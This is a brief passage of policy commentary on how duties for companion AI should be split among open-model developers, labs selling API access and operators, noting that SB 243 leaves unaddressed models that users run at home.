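Lange proposes matching each party's duties to the control it still has, which seems the most defensible approach. The developer of an open model controls its release, so it could first test the model in a companion role and publish the results. A laboratory that sells access through its own servers could have greater duties, since it can monitor use and cut off a customer. The operator would remain responsible for the crisis protocol, because only it sees the user's message in time to respond.

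SB 243 applies to operators, and there is no operator when a user runs the community's model at home, the case that Lange leaves open. Only the developer and the hobbyist had a chance to make that model safer.
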